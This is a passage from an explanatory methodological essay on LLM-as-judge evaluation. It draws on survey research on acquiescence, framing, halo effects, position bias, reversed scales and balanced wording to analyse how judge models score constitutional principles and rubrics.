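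Neither content nor positive or negative framing can explain that, so something else must have differed between the lists. It may have been the order in which the judge saw the two responses. The researchers randomized the order, but if they did so once per list rather than once per principle, a judge's preference for the first response would have made principles in the same list group together. This is a guess, and a new run randomizing the order for every verdict would test it.

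Anthropic's principles are more informative here because they come from one list and still split into two main clusters. The split largely follows whether a principle is framed negatively, as something a response should avoid, or positively. Kyrychenko and colleagues report the framing of 17 principles in these clusters. Eight of the ten in the caution cluster are negative, and six of the seven in the rights cluster are positive.

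The caution cluster could therefore be partly a wording factor. The judge might sometimes have overlooked the word "least". Or, when a principle did not apply, "least likely to offend" might have nudged the judge towards the more guarded response and "most supportive" towards the warmer one. An ordinary habit of agreeing could not have produced the cluster, because the judge had to choose A or B and no principle was reverse-keyed.

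Content is also a reasonable explanation for the clusters. The caution cluster contains several principles about offending other cultures and about an AI claiming feelings or power, which belong together however they are phrased. The rights cluster includes some plainly negative sentences, such as an instruction to choose the response that "minimizes toxicity, racism, sexism, and social bias". Rewriting each cluster's principles with the opposite framing and repeating the analysis would show which explanation is better. If the rewritten principles changed clusters, wording would be responsible.

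### Do positive principles work better?

Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared the two framings directly. Two of them labelled every principle as positive or negative, and a regression gave an odds ratio of 1.27 in favor of positive framing (95% CI 1.22 to 1.32). They describe positive principles as 27% more likely to match human preferences.

That overstates the effect, because an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of a match are the chance of a match divided by the chance of a mismatch. If negative principles matched people's choices 55% of the time, the odds would be 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, which is a probability of 61%, about 6 percentage points higher. A 27% increase in the probability itself would have raised it from 55% to 70%, well above the average for any principle in the study.

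The comparison also doesn't show that rewording a principle would gain those 6 points, because the researchers labelled principles they had collected and did not write each one both ways. Their example contrasts "most reliable" with "least unreliable", but neither is among the 185 principles. The groups also differ in content. The positive group includes "Choose the response that is more helpful", and the negative group includes principles against giving financial advice or building a relationship with the user. People who ask a question usually want an answer, so a principle favouring helpfulness would match their preferences more often however it was worded.

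Contreras used a design that avoids this problem. Each request asking a judge model to rate a chatbot's writing included, for each trait, either the forward-keyed or the reverse-keyed version of the statement, chosen at random. Contreras then flipped the reversed ratings. Because the direction was random, it could not depend on the subject of the statement. The same method would work for positive and negative principles.

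### Framing after training

For the second half of C3AI, Kyrychenko and colleagues trained two small models to be harmless. One used all 58 of Anthropic's principles. The other used 15 of them, which the graph analysis had selected as the least redundant and the most consistently grouped. The shorter list did about as well as the full one:

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
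|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

This suggests that a constitution can contain many sentences that add little. It doesn't show that the graph analysis was a good way to choose principles, because the researchers did not train a model on 15 principles picked at random.

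They then tested whether the models followed each principle by having Llama-3-8B compare each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the original model's and choose the better answer according to that principle. This time the negatively framed principles seemed to do better. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates for the trained models were negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positive. The researchers suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals.

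There are exceptions at both ends. The lowest score, 23% for the model trained on 58 principles, went to a negative principle about showing moral awareness without sounding condescending. Four of the eight successful negative principles are close variants of one sentence about not offending people from non-Western cultures, so they hardly count as separate successes. The training data was also all about harmlessness, and a model that has become more guarded will tend to win on aggression and medical advice and lose on friendliness, however the principles are framed.

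Two of the positive principles provide a better test of wording, apparently by accident, because they list the same three qualities. One reads "Choose the response that is most harmless, helpful, and honest", and the other "Choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The model trained on 58 principles won 57.7% of comparisons under the first and 33.7% under the second. The figures for the model trained on 15 principles were 58.0% and 32.0%.

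The answers were the same both times, so at least 72 of the 300 verdicts on the first model must have changed. Chance variation in a sample of 300 is far too small to explain this. The judge may have given most weight to whichever quality was listed first, which would favor a model trained for harmlessness when "harmless" came first. That would fit the problem with principles that combine several requirements without saying how to weigh them. This evidence comes from only one pair of sentences and one small judge from 2024, but the pair is closer to a controlled comparison than the study's main result on framing, and the difference is four times as large.

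### When every criterion gets the same score

Principles can also fail to form groups because the judge gives them all nearly the same score. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models compare responses to the 500 difficult user requests in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93.

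If that happens in training, the weights in a rubric hardly matter. Two scores that rise and fall together will produce almost the same ranking of responses under any weights, even if a developer gives safety five times the weight of style.

GPT-4o-mini's five scores accounted for about 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores accounted for only 10% to 13% of the variation in its verdicts when its reasoning was switched off. Part of this gap could be a formatting problem, since the researchers recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract an answer. The judges are also old by now, and stronger models may follow their rubrics more closely.

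High correlations between criteria do not prove a halo effect, because good responses are often correct, complete and well written at the same time. Leniency towards a particular response raises its forward-keyed and flipped reverse-keyed scores alike, as real quality does, so the correlations do not show which one is responsible.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) shows that a single broad factor can appear without a halo effect within individual responses. Claude Opus 4.5 judged how 24 models behaved in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, privacy and accepting correction. One factor explained 60.2% of the differences between models. Each behavior had its own scenarios, so the judge's impression of one conversation could not have affected the scores for other behaviors, though the judge might still have favored some models' style throughout. A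 more ordinary explanation for the factor is that some developers worked harder on all of these behaviors, and that more capable models do better on most of them. The factor correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability.

Another result from the same study does look like judging by overall impression. On 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.84. The judge and the people also marked which of the listed good and bad behaviors had occurred. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the judge's choices matched the human majority's at 0.69 for good behaviors and only 0.11 for bad ones. So the judge and the people often reached the same score for different reasons. Petrova and Burden think unclear criteria or the design of the annotation page may partly explain the mismatch.

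Sunkavalli tried to measure the halo effect using the five separate marks that each Brazilian essay received. A statistical model first removed the effects of essay quality and judge severity. If the marks were otherwise independent, the residuals should have been roughly uncorrelated. Instead, their average correlation was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

Human examiners have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges had a stronger halo than trained people, but it compared marks for Portuguese essays with marks for English ones. A later check compared the judges' and humans' marks for the same English essays. In one set, the typical judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. In the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open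 because this check was not planned.

Asking about one criterion at a time seems to reduce the halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each quality in a separate request, the typical halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Feuer and colleagues also scored criteria separately, which changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of models. Someone who only wants to rank models may therefore not need the extra requests. A developer who relies on the weights in a rubric has more reason to make them, although neither study showed that the separate scores were more accurate.

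## Does the answer format change the judgement?

Survey writers choose the answers on offer as well as the question. They usually choose a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which fits any statement but invites acquiescence. Many survey researchers would replace it with item-specific answers, which name the quality itself. For example, they would ask people to rate their health from "excellent" to "very bad" instead of asking how far they agree that their health is excellent.

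Developers make a similar choice when they ask a judge model for a pass or fail, a number, or the better of two responses.

### Answers that name the quality

Agree/disagree questions take extra mental steps. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) trace those steps in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, using the statement that medical researchers "work extremely hard" to protect participants' privacy. A respondent first decides how hard researchers work, for example "pretty hard". With item-specific answers, they then pick the nearest option. With agree/disagree answers, they must also compare "pretty hard" with "extremely hard" and decide whether the gap counts as disagreement. Two people who both think "pretty hard" might therefore answer differently, one agreeing because the two phrases are close and the other disagreeing because "pretty hard" falls short.

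*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reports four experiments within the European Social Survey that compared the two formats. Respondents answered questions on the same subjects twice, about an hour apart, and randomly chosen groups got different formats the second time. The researchers estimated each question's quality, the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself. Quality is reliability multiplied by validity, and validity here means how little the answers depend on a person's way of using the format.

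| Subject | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 (a "not at all true" to "very true" scale) |
| Whether to admit immigrants | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

Adding points to the agree/disagree scale lowered measurement quality. For questions about the effects of immigration, quality was 0.44 to 0.47 with five points and 0.21 to 0.32 with eleven.

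The real gap may be smaller than the one in the table. In every experiment, one item-specific format had a validity of exactly 1 in every country, which looks more like an assumption of the statistical model than a finding. When the researchers repeated the item-specific questions about admitting immigrants, the estimated validity was 0.82 to 0.88, still well above the 0.50 to 0.65 for agree/disagree. The questions also differed slightly in content, since the item-specific ones were about whether to admit many, some, a few or no people, and the agree/disagree ones were about whether the country should admit "more".

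Other studies found less difference. Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments. Of those that measured validity, three favored item-specific answers, six found no consistent difference, and none favored agree/disagree. On reliability, five favored item-specific answers, two favored agree/disagree, and two found no difference. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the formats using questions from the 2012 American National Election Study about political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics. Item-specific answers were no more reliable or valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. So item-specific answers seem worth using, but their benefit probably depends on the question.

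It is easy to make the same change to an AI principle:

| Format | Question for the judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree | "The response is very polite." | Strongly disagree, disagree, neither, agree, strongly agree |
| Item-specific | "How polite is the response?" | Not at all, slightly, moderately, very, extremely |

A judge that finds a response moderately polite can choose exactly that answer to the item-specific question, but with the agree/disagree version it has to decide how strongly to disagree. The item-specific scale still puts a neutral reply and an insult together under "not at all polite". A developer who wants to separate them could use a scale from "very rude" to "very polite", with "neither" in the middle.

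The evidence for naming the quality in the answer options comes from people, and the nearest test on models is not encouraging. Braun's study of legal texts used labels such as "Valid" and "Void", but in English three of the five models came much closer to the correct share when they answered yes or no instead. The labels may have removed a preference for "yes" or "no" but introduced one for the first label.

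### Passing, rating and choosing

The effect of a lean towards yes depends on what the developer does with the answers. Suppose a judge adds half a point to every rating on a five-point scale, and a response needs 3 to pass. Response A deserves 3.4 and response B deserves 2.8:

| | Without the lean | With the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A 3.4, B 2.8 | A 3.9, B 3.3 |
| Pass or fail | A passes, B fails | Both pass |
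| Difference between A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lean raises the average rating and the pass rate, but it doesn't change the difference between A and B, because (3.4 + 0.5) − (2.8 + 0.5) is still 0.6. A constant lean therefore can't make B score higher than A. If the developer asks directly which response is better, there is no "yes" to lean towards.

A constant lean can still hide a difference between responses. If a judge has to give whole numbers up to 5, responses A and B that deserve 4.6 and 4.2 would get 5 and 4 without the lean, but both would get 5 with it. A lean that isn't constant can also reverse the order. If B is long and A is short, a judge that adds 0.8 to long responses and nothing to short ones would prefer B, even when asked to choose between them directly.

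The formats also provide different information. A judge choosing between two insulting replies must still pick one, so the choice can't show that both were unacceptable. A developer who wants to know whether a model meets a standard needs pass/fail verdicts or ratings. For training that only compares responses to the same prompt, knowing which response is better may be enough, and a lenient pass/fail judge would often miss that difference by passing both.

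### Preferring a position or a letter

In a direct choice, a judge may favor a response because of its position or the letter that labels it. Suppose d is how much better the first response is, and p is how strongly the judge favors the first position. The judge picks the first response when d + p is above zero. With d = 0.6 and p = −0.8, the total is −0.2, so the judge picks the second response even though it is worse.

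Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured models' preference for particular answer letters. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. They reordered the answers so that each one appeared under different letters. On a question with two options, a model with no such preference would choose "A" half the time.

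All the models were substantially biased in how often they chose "A", and the bias was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Models trained to follow instructions were about as biased as the others. The bias remained when the researchers moved the option labelled "A" to other positions, so the letter itself mattered. Survey respondents similarly tend to choose the first answer they read, but they are responding to its position rather than its letter. After the researchers averaged over the different orders, the answers of models without instruction training were spread almost evenly across the options, so most of what had seemed to distinguish these models came from the order and the letters.

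The survey questions covered things such as sex and health insurance, for which a language model has no true answer. A judge comparing a polite reply with a rude one can base its choice on the difference between them, so bias towards a particular answer letter should matter most when the two responses are nearly equal or the principle is irrelevant to them.

Judge models have position preferences. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 that reported this and related biases. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. If d is the judge's preference for the response shown first in the first request, and p is its preference for the first position, then its leaning towards the first position is d + p in the first request and −d + p in the second. Subtracting the second from the first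 leaves 2d, so the position preference disappears if it is the same both times. If the judge gives only a letter, the developer can keep the verdicts that favor the same response in both orders and treat the rest as ties. Asking once per pair in a random order takes half as many requests and stops the errors from consistently favoring one kind of response, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

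In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of responses to reduce position effects. They had six language models extract principles from people's choices between responses, then apply those principles to new pairs. When the same model repeated a comparison and considered the principle relevant both times, it favored the same response in 80.5% of cases. Different models agreed in 72.2% of cases. Because a model's verdict changed in about a fifth of these repeats, a change after a swap doesn't always show a position preference.

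### When the numbers run the other way

Rating each response separately avoids position preferences, but the numbers on the scale can still bias the ratings. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the numbers on a rubric while keeping the descriptions, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. To compare the results, they converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale, using 6 − s for five-point scales and 11 − s for ten-point scales.

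Suppose a judge gives a response 4 on the usual scale. If it follows the descriptions, it will give the same response 2 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 4. If it chooses 4 again regardless of the description, that score converts to 2, so the judgement has changed even though the rubric still means the same thing.

They tested seven judges on five collections of responses. SummEval contains summaries, which the judges rated for coherence, consistency and relevance. BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for each task. MT-Bench contains conversations, which the judges rated out of ten. JudgeBench and RewardBench contain pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, but the judges rated each response separately.

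Judges don't always repeat their scores, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the usual scale twice and used the agreement between those identical runs as a baseline. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in both runs 97.7% of the time, but its usual and reversed scores matched only 80.8% of the time, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's usual and reversed scores matched about as often, 81.9% of the time, but it repeated its scores only 86.2% of the time, so the reversal lowered its agreement by only about 4 points. Without the baseline, the two judges would have looked about equally sensitive to the direction of the scale.

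These are the losses for every combination, in percentage points:

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
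| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The loss exceeded 2 points (0.02 as a proportion) in 30 of the 35 combinations. Kim and colleagues chose that threshold to indicate practical importance, not statistical significance. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval for the loss was also entirely above zero. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, on which two scores are less likely to match exactly, so its figures are not comparable with the others. A larger model was not necessarily better, as the larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one on four of the five collections.

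The size of the loss also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost most on coherence or relevance and least on consistency, which measures whether a summary agrees with its source. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely more on the numbers when they have nothing definite to check. But GPT-5.4 lost most on consistency, and safety was among the worst-affected criteria on BiGGen-Bench even though the safety rubrics were fairly explicit.

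Exact agreement counts a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1, and it doesn't show whether judges favor high numbers or which scale produced the errors. Judges have probably seen far more scales on which 5 is best, so they might make mistakes only on the reversed scale.

### Does averaging the two scales help?

Kim and colleagues also averaged each usual score with the converted reversed score. This combines two numberings of one rubric, not two opposite wordings of a principle. They compared the judges' scores with human ratings on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. Agreement rose by 0.003 to 0.040 in 13 of the 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, and nine of these gains were statistically clear. Agreement fell by 0.002 for GPT-5.4 on SummEval.

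On the other three collections, averaging made the judges more accurate at identifying the better response in 17 of 21 combinations and less accurate in two. The largest gain was 3.3 percentage points.

But averaging uses two runs, and two runs might be better than one whatever the scale. Kim and colleagues also compared the methods with two runs each, using four openly available judges. Mixing one usual run with one reversed run did not clearly beat both two usual runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 combinations. On RewardBench, mixing gave Gemma-4-31B an accuracy 2.84 points higher than two usual runs, but only 0.19 points higher than two reversed runs, so the reversed scale itself seems to have worked better there. On SummEval, Gemma's mixed average agreed slightly less with people than the average of two usual runs did.

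Averaging both directions therefore makes scores depend less on an arbitrary choice of scale, but the gain in agreement with humans is not good evidence that opposite errors cancelled out. Half-point averages also break ties between responses, which alone can change the agreement figures. A developer with a fixed budget would need to compare this average with the average of two ordinary runs before adopting it.

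Some rubrics are already reversed, though not as a deliberate test, because a high score for severity or risk means something bad. Two judges in the study of emotional-support conversations apparently used a severity scale in opposite directions. Describing what each number means makes the intended direction clear, though it doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow the descriptions.

### When a principle does not apply

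Survey respondents sometimes have no opinion to report. A "don't know" option lets them say so instead of inventing one, but it also gives people who do have an opinion an easy way to avoid thinking about it. Without that option, the answers may be mostly noise. Saris and colleagues asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which many people have no way of knowing. Item-specific answer options could not make up for that lack of knowledge, and the question's quality was only 0.21, compared with about 0.75 for the other two questions about doctors.

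Respondents may choose a middle option such as "neither agree nor disagree" because they think the truth lies in the middle, because they are unsure, or because the question doesn't apply. If a judge gives a gardening response 3 out of 5 for dose accuracy because it mentions no dose, the score will count in the average as if the response were moderately accurate.

Clifford and colleagues let their judges answer "A", "B" or "None" for each principle, but discouraged them from choosing "None". They told the judge to be decisive, to "Only use 'None' if the rule truly cannot apply to either text", and "When uncertain, choose the one that fits better overall." This encourages a judge to rely on its general impression when the principle doesn't favour either text. They also meant "None" to cover ties, but a judge following these instructions would pick a winner in most of them.

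The judges still often answered "None". Depending on the model and the data, the typical principle from the standard extraction method applied to between 0% and 18% of the test pairs. Many of the principles were very narrow, such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags." Different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied, and the same model agreed with itself 87.0% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two models that each marked a principle as relevant 17% of the time at random would still agree in about 72% of cases, mostly by both answering "None".

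For the final verdict, the judge saw the whole list of principles and had to reply with only "A" or "B". Clifford and colleagues compared this with a simple count of the separate votes for each principle. The two methods agreed on 73.4% of pairs. The forced verdict matched people's choices slightly more often than the count did (64.5% compared with 60.7%).

The judge may have done better because it used standards outside the list. In one run, DeepSeek v3.1 used 30 principles that applied to an average of 6.9% of the test pairs, or about two votes per pair. At least half the principles applied to none of the pairs. The forced verdict still matched people's choices 68.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the count. When Clifford and colleagues used a method that rewrote weak principles and made them apply more widely, the average gap between the forced verdict and the count shrank from 3.8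 points to 0.9.

Forcing the judge to choose matters for training because the labels look the same whether or not the principle decided them. If a principle applies to only 100 of 1,000 pairs, the other 900 labels come from something else, perhaps general quality, a preference for the letter "A", or chance. The judge in Kyrychenko and colleagues' study had to choose in this way for every principle. A "does not apply" answer would let a developer leave out the pairs that the principle doesn't cover.

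In a rubric, the developer also has to decide how to score a "doesn't apply" answer. Suppose a response meets a criterion with weight 5 and fails one with weight 2, and a third with weight 3 doesn't apply. Counting the third as failed gives a reward of 0.5, and counting it as met gives 0.8. Leaving it out of both the points earned and the points available gives 5/7, or about 0.71.

Letting the response determine which criteria to leave out creates an incentive to avoid them. For example, a criterion about the warnings that must accompany medical advice would not apply to a response that gave no advice, so a model could learn to avoid the subject. It is safer to decide which criteria apply from the user's request alone, before seeing any response. If the request calls for advice, a response that gives none should fail the criterion.

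## Does mixing positive and negative wordings cancel the bias?

The classic remedy for acquiescence is a balanced scale, which has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Rensis Likert proposed it in 1932. According to *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, he wanted half the items to refer to the opposite pole of an attitude, so that people with a real opinion would agree with only half of them. Someone who agrees with everything then scores near the middle of the scale instead of at the top.

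A developer could do the same with AI principles by having a judge rate each reply on both "The response is polite" and "The response is rude", reversing the second rating, and averaging the two.

### Why the bias cancels

The fairly polite person from the earlier example has a true position of 4 and leans towards agreeing by 0.5, so they answer 4.5 to a forward-keyed item and 2.5 to a reverse-keyed one. Flipping the second answer gives 3.5 (6 − 2.5), and the average of 4.5 and 3.5 is 4. For any true position θ and bias b, the forward answer is θ + b and the flipped reverse answer is θ − b, so the bias cancels and the average is θ.

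The researcher doesn't need to know b to cancel the bias, but the scale must have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A scale with seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items still has a bias of 0.4b.

The cancellation is incomplete near the ends of the scale. If the person's true position is 4.8, the forward answer would be 5.3, but the scale stops at 5. The flipped reverse answer is still 4.3, so the average is 4.65 rather than 4.8. A judge that gives most good responses top marks will often reach this limit.

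Balancing also does not correct leniency. A judge that overrates a reply will score it too high on "polite" and too low on "rude", and once the "rude" score is reversed, both errors raise the total. Contreras's random keying should have mostly averaged out a habit of agreeing, yet the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A judge that treats length as verbosity will make the same mistake with either wording. There is better evidence that judge models are lenient than that they are acquiescent, so balancing targets the less certain problem.

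### What balanced scales gain

In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) tested balanced scales on 12,987 public school students in São Paulo state, Brazil. The students rated themselves on skills such as self-management, and each skill had as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. The researchers scored the two kinds separately. Both scores should have measured the same skill, but their correlation averaged only 0.26.

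The researchers then estimated each student's bias from 54 pairs of opposite items by averaging all 108 answers without flipping any. A student with no bias should average about 3, whatever their skills. After the researchers subtracted each student's average from their answers, the correlation rose to 0.70. The method itself causes a little of that rise, because the average includes the answers it is used to correct. But the same correction would create a correlation of only about 0.11 if applied to ten unrelated scores.

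The students' results on state tests of language and mathematics provide a more independent check. These are the average correlations between the skill scores and the test results:

| Skill score | Language, uncorrected | Language, corrected | Mathematics, uncorrected | Mathematics, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Reverse-keyed items only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

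Primi and colleagues explain this by noting that people who agree with everything tend to do slightly worse on tests. Their agreement raises their forward-keyed scores, which hides the link between skills and test results, and lowers their reverse-keyed scores, which exaggerates it. Correcting for the bias removed the difference.

The students as a group hardly leaned toward agreeing or disagreeing, with an average of 2.92. The distortion came from differences between students, whose averages typically varied by about 0.35 points. The same should hold for a judge model that compares responses. A constant bias doesn't change the differences between responses, so balancing positive and negative wordings helps a comparison only if the judge agrees more readily about some responses than about others.

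### What they cost

Solís Salazar (2015), in *The dilemma of combining positive and negative items in scales*, was much less favorable to mixing. Interviewers telephoned three groups of 233 people in Costa Rica and read them 15 statements about society. One group heard only positive statements, such as "I think people are generous". The other two heard about half the statements reversed. One of these groups heard seven statements reversed with "not", and the other heard five reversed with antonyms and three with "not".

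Internal consistency was between 0.72 and 0.78 on the three parts of the all-positive questionnaire, and between 0.20 and 0.52 on the two mixed ones. The share of people who gave at least one pair of strongly contradictory answers rose from 10% on the all-positive questionnaire to 25% and 30% on the mixed ones. Mixing also had a small benefit, since the number of favorable answers fell from 7.4 out of 15 to 6.7 and 6.4, as would be expected if some people had been agreeing with the positive statements out of habit.

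Contradictions rose partly because mixed wording makes them easier to detect. Someone who strongly agrees with everything contradicts themselves on a mixed questionnaire but looks consistent on an all-positive one. The setting also made reversed items harder to answer, because people heard them over the phone after 35 other questions.

In *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018) gave 374 Spanish adults three forms of a questionnaire about self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle difficulties. Each person took all three forms, at least a week apart, so the study did not have to compare different groups.

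| Form | Internal consistency | Fit of a single factor (above 0.90 is acceptable) | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 positive items | 0.93 | 0.90 | 72.1 |
| 20 reversed items | 0.92 | 0.91 | 77.3 |
| 10 of each | 0.88 | 0.75 | 74.2 |

Only the two unmixed forms seemed to measure a single thing. The researchers concluded that mixing does more harm than good. *To be Direct or not*, a study in which 1,419 adults answered a questionnaire about grit, found the same pattern and also advised against mixed scales.

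But the average scores are close to what cancellation predicts. The unmixed forms averaged 72.1 and 77.3, so the mixed form should average about 74.7, and it averaged 74.2. The gap between the unmixed forms also need not come from a habit of disagreeing. While 38% of people totally agreed with "I am able to organize my own work", 48% totally disagreed with "I am incapable of organizing my own work". A moderately organized person can firmly reject "incapable" without fully endorsing "able".

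### A tidier scale can be a worse measure

As the questionnaires given to language models showed, a habit of agreeing can make an all-positive scale look more consistent than it is. The variances from the earlier factor example (1 for the trait, 0.25 for the bias and 0.75 for the random error on each item) show what this does to the average of six items:

| | Six forward-keyed items | Three of each |
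|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from the bias | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance from random error | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Share of the variance from the trait | 73% | 89% |
| Internal consistency | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The balanced scale is more accurate but less internally consistent. Similarly, in Brazil, correcting for the bias lowered average internal consistency from about 0.76 to 0.66 but doubled the forward-keyed scores' correlation with the language test. Neither Solís Salazar nor Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues compared their scores with an outside measure of this kind, so they showed that mixed scales are less internally consistent, but not that they are less accurate.

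Bias probably doesn't explain all the inconsistency, though. For bias to account for the fall from 0.72 to 0.20 on one of Solís Salazar's scales, the variance in people's readiness to agree would have to be more than twice the variance in their opinions. Confusion, or statements that weren't true opposites, must also have played a part.

Elek and colleagues found no consensus in this literature. They argue for keeping reversed items, partly because removing them only hides the question of whether a scale measures one thing. They also point out that an all-positive scale cannot separate people in the middle from people at the low end, because both groups disagree with the items. Similarly, a judge that only checks whether a response is polite cannot separate neutral replies from rude ones. If it also checks whether the response is rude, and the developer reverses that verdict and averages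 the two, a polite reply scores 1, a neutral one 0.5, and an insult 0. Answering "no" to both questions is consistent and identifies the reply as neutral.

### Who gives contradictory answers?

Whether to mix wordings depends partly on why respondents contradict themselves. In *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, Steinmann reviews studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents as inconsistent, and considers whether they were careless or read poorly. Reversed items help researchers find and remove careless answers, but they cause poor readers to make mistakes that an all-positive scale would have avoided.

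Inconsistent respondents do worse on reading and mathematics tests, but careless people may also be careless in tests. Age is more informative, because young children read less well than teenagers but probably take questionnaires more seriously. Steinmann and two colleagues compared fourth-graders with eighth-graders in all 38 countries that tested both in 2019, and found more inconsistency among the younger children. In an eye-tracking study, some people looked longer at negatively worded items and still answered inconsistently, which also suggests that they found the items difficult rather than that they weren't paying attention. Steinmann recommends all-positive wording for weak readers, and clear antonyms if a survey mixes wordings anyway.

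A judge model's equivalent of reading skill is how reliably it handles a reversed criterion. The cheaper judges Han and Kim tested changed their verdicts between affirmative and negated wordings far more often than Claude Opus 5.5 did, so a balanced set of criteria that works with a strong judge might add errors with a cheap one.

### When the judge reads the reversed wording backwards

Suppose a judge treats "The response is rude" as if it said "polite" with probability p. It has the same bias b in either case, and m is the midpoint of the scale. When it reads correctly, the flipped rating is θ − b. When it reads backwards, it answers θ + b, which flips to 2m − θ − b. On average:

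flipped reverse rating = m + (1 − 2p)(θ − m) − b

average with the forward rating = m + (1 − p)(θ − m)

The bias still cancels, but the distance from the midpoint is multiplied by 1 − p. With θ = 4, m = 3, b = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the forward wording alone gives 4.5, and the balanced pair gives 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. The pair's average error is p times the distance between θ and the midpoint, so in this example it is smaller than the forward wording's error of 0.5 as long as p is below 0.5.

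That is good enough for estimating the average politeness of many responses. It can be worse for choosing between two of them, because the pair of wordings gives a single response a 4 when the judge reads correctly and a 3 when it doesn't, rather than the average of 3.9.

Balancing positive and negative wordings can make a judge choose the worse response, even when the bias it removes didn't affect the choice. Suppose response A deserves 4 and response B deserves 3.4. The positive wording adds 0.5 to both scores, so A always wins, 4.5 to 3.9. With the balanced pair, A gets 4 and B gets 3.4, but either score drops to 3 if the judge misreads the negative wording. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of misreading it for each response, it misreads it for A but not B in 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9), and B wins. In another 1% it misreads it for both, and they tie.

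Misreadings may also concentrate on a few criteria, as they did in Han and Kim's experiment. If a judge always reads one reversed criterion backwards, p is 1 and every response scores exactly 3 on that pair. The criterion then has no effect on training, even though the average across the whole rubric may look normal.

### Has anyone tested it on models?

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) studied the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. They gave GPT-4 a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. On the standard version, which mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, GPT-4's scores moved an average of 0.81 points towards the desirable end of the five-point scale when it answered 20 questions at once instead of one at a time, apparently because a larger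 batch made it clearer that this was a personality test. The shift was 0.76 points when every item was worded positively and 0.38 when every item was reversed.

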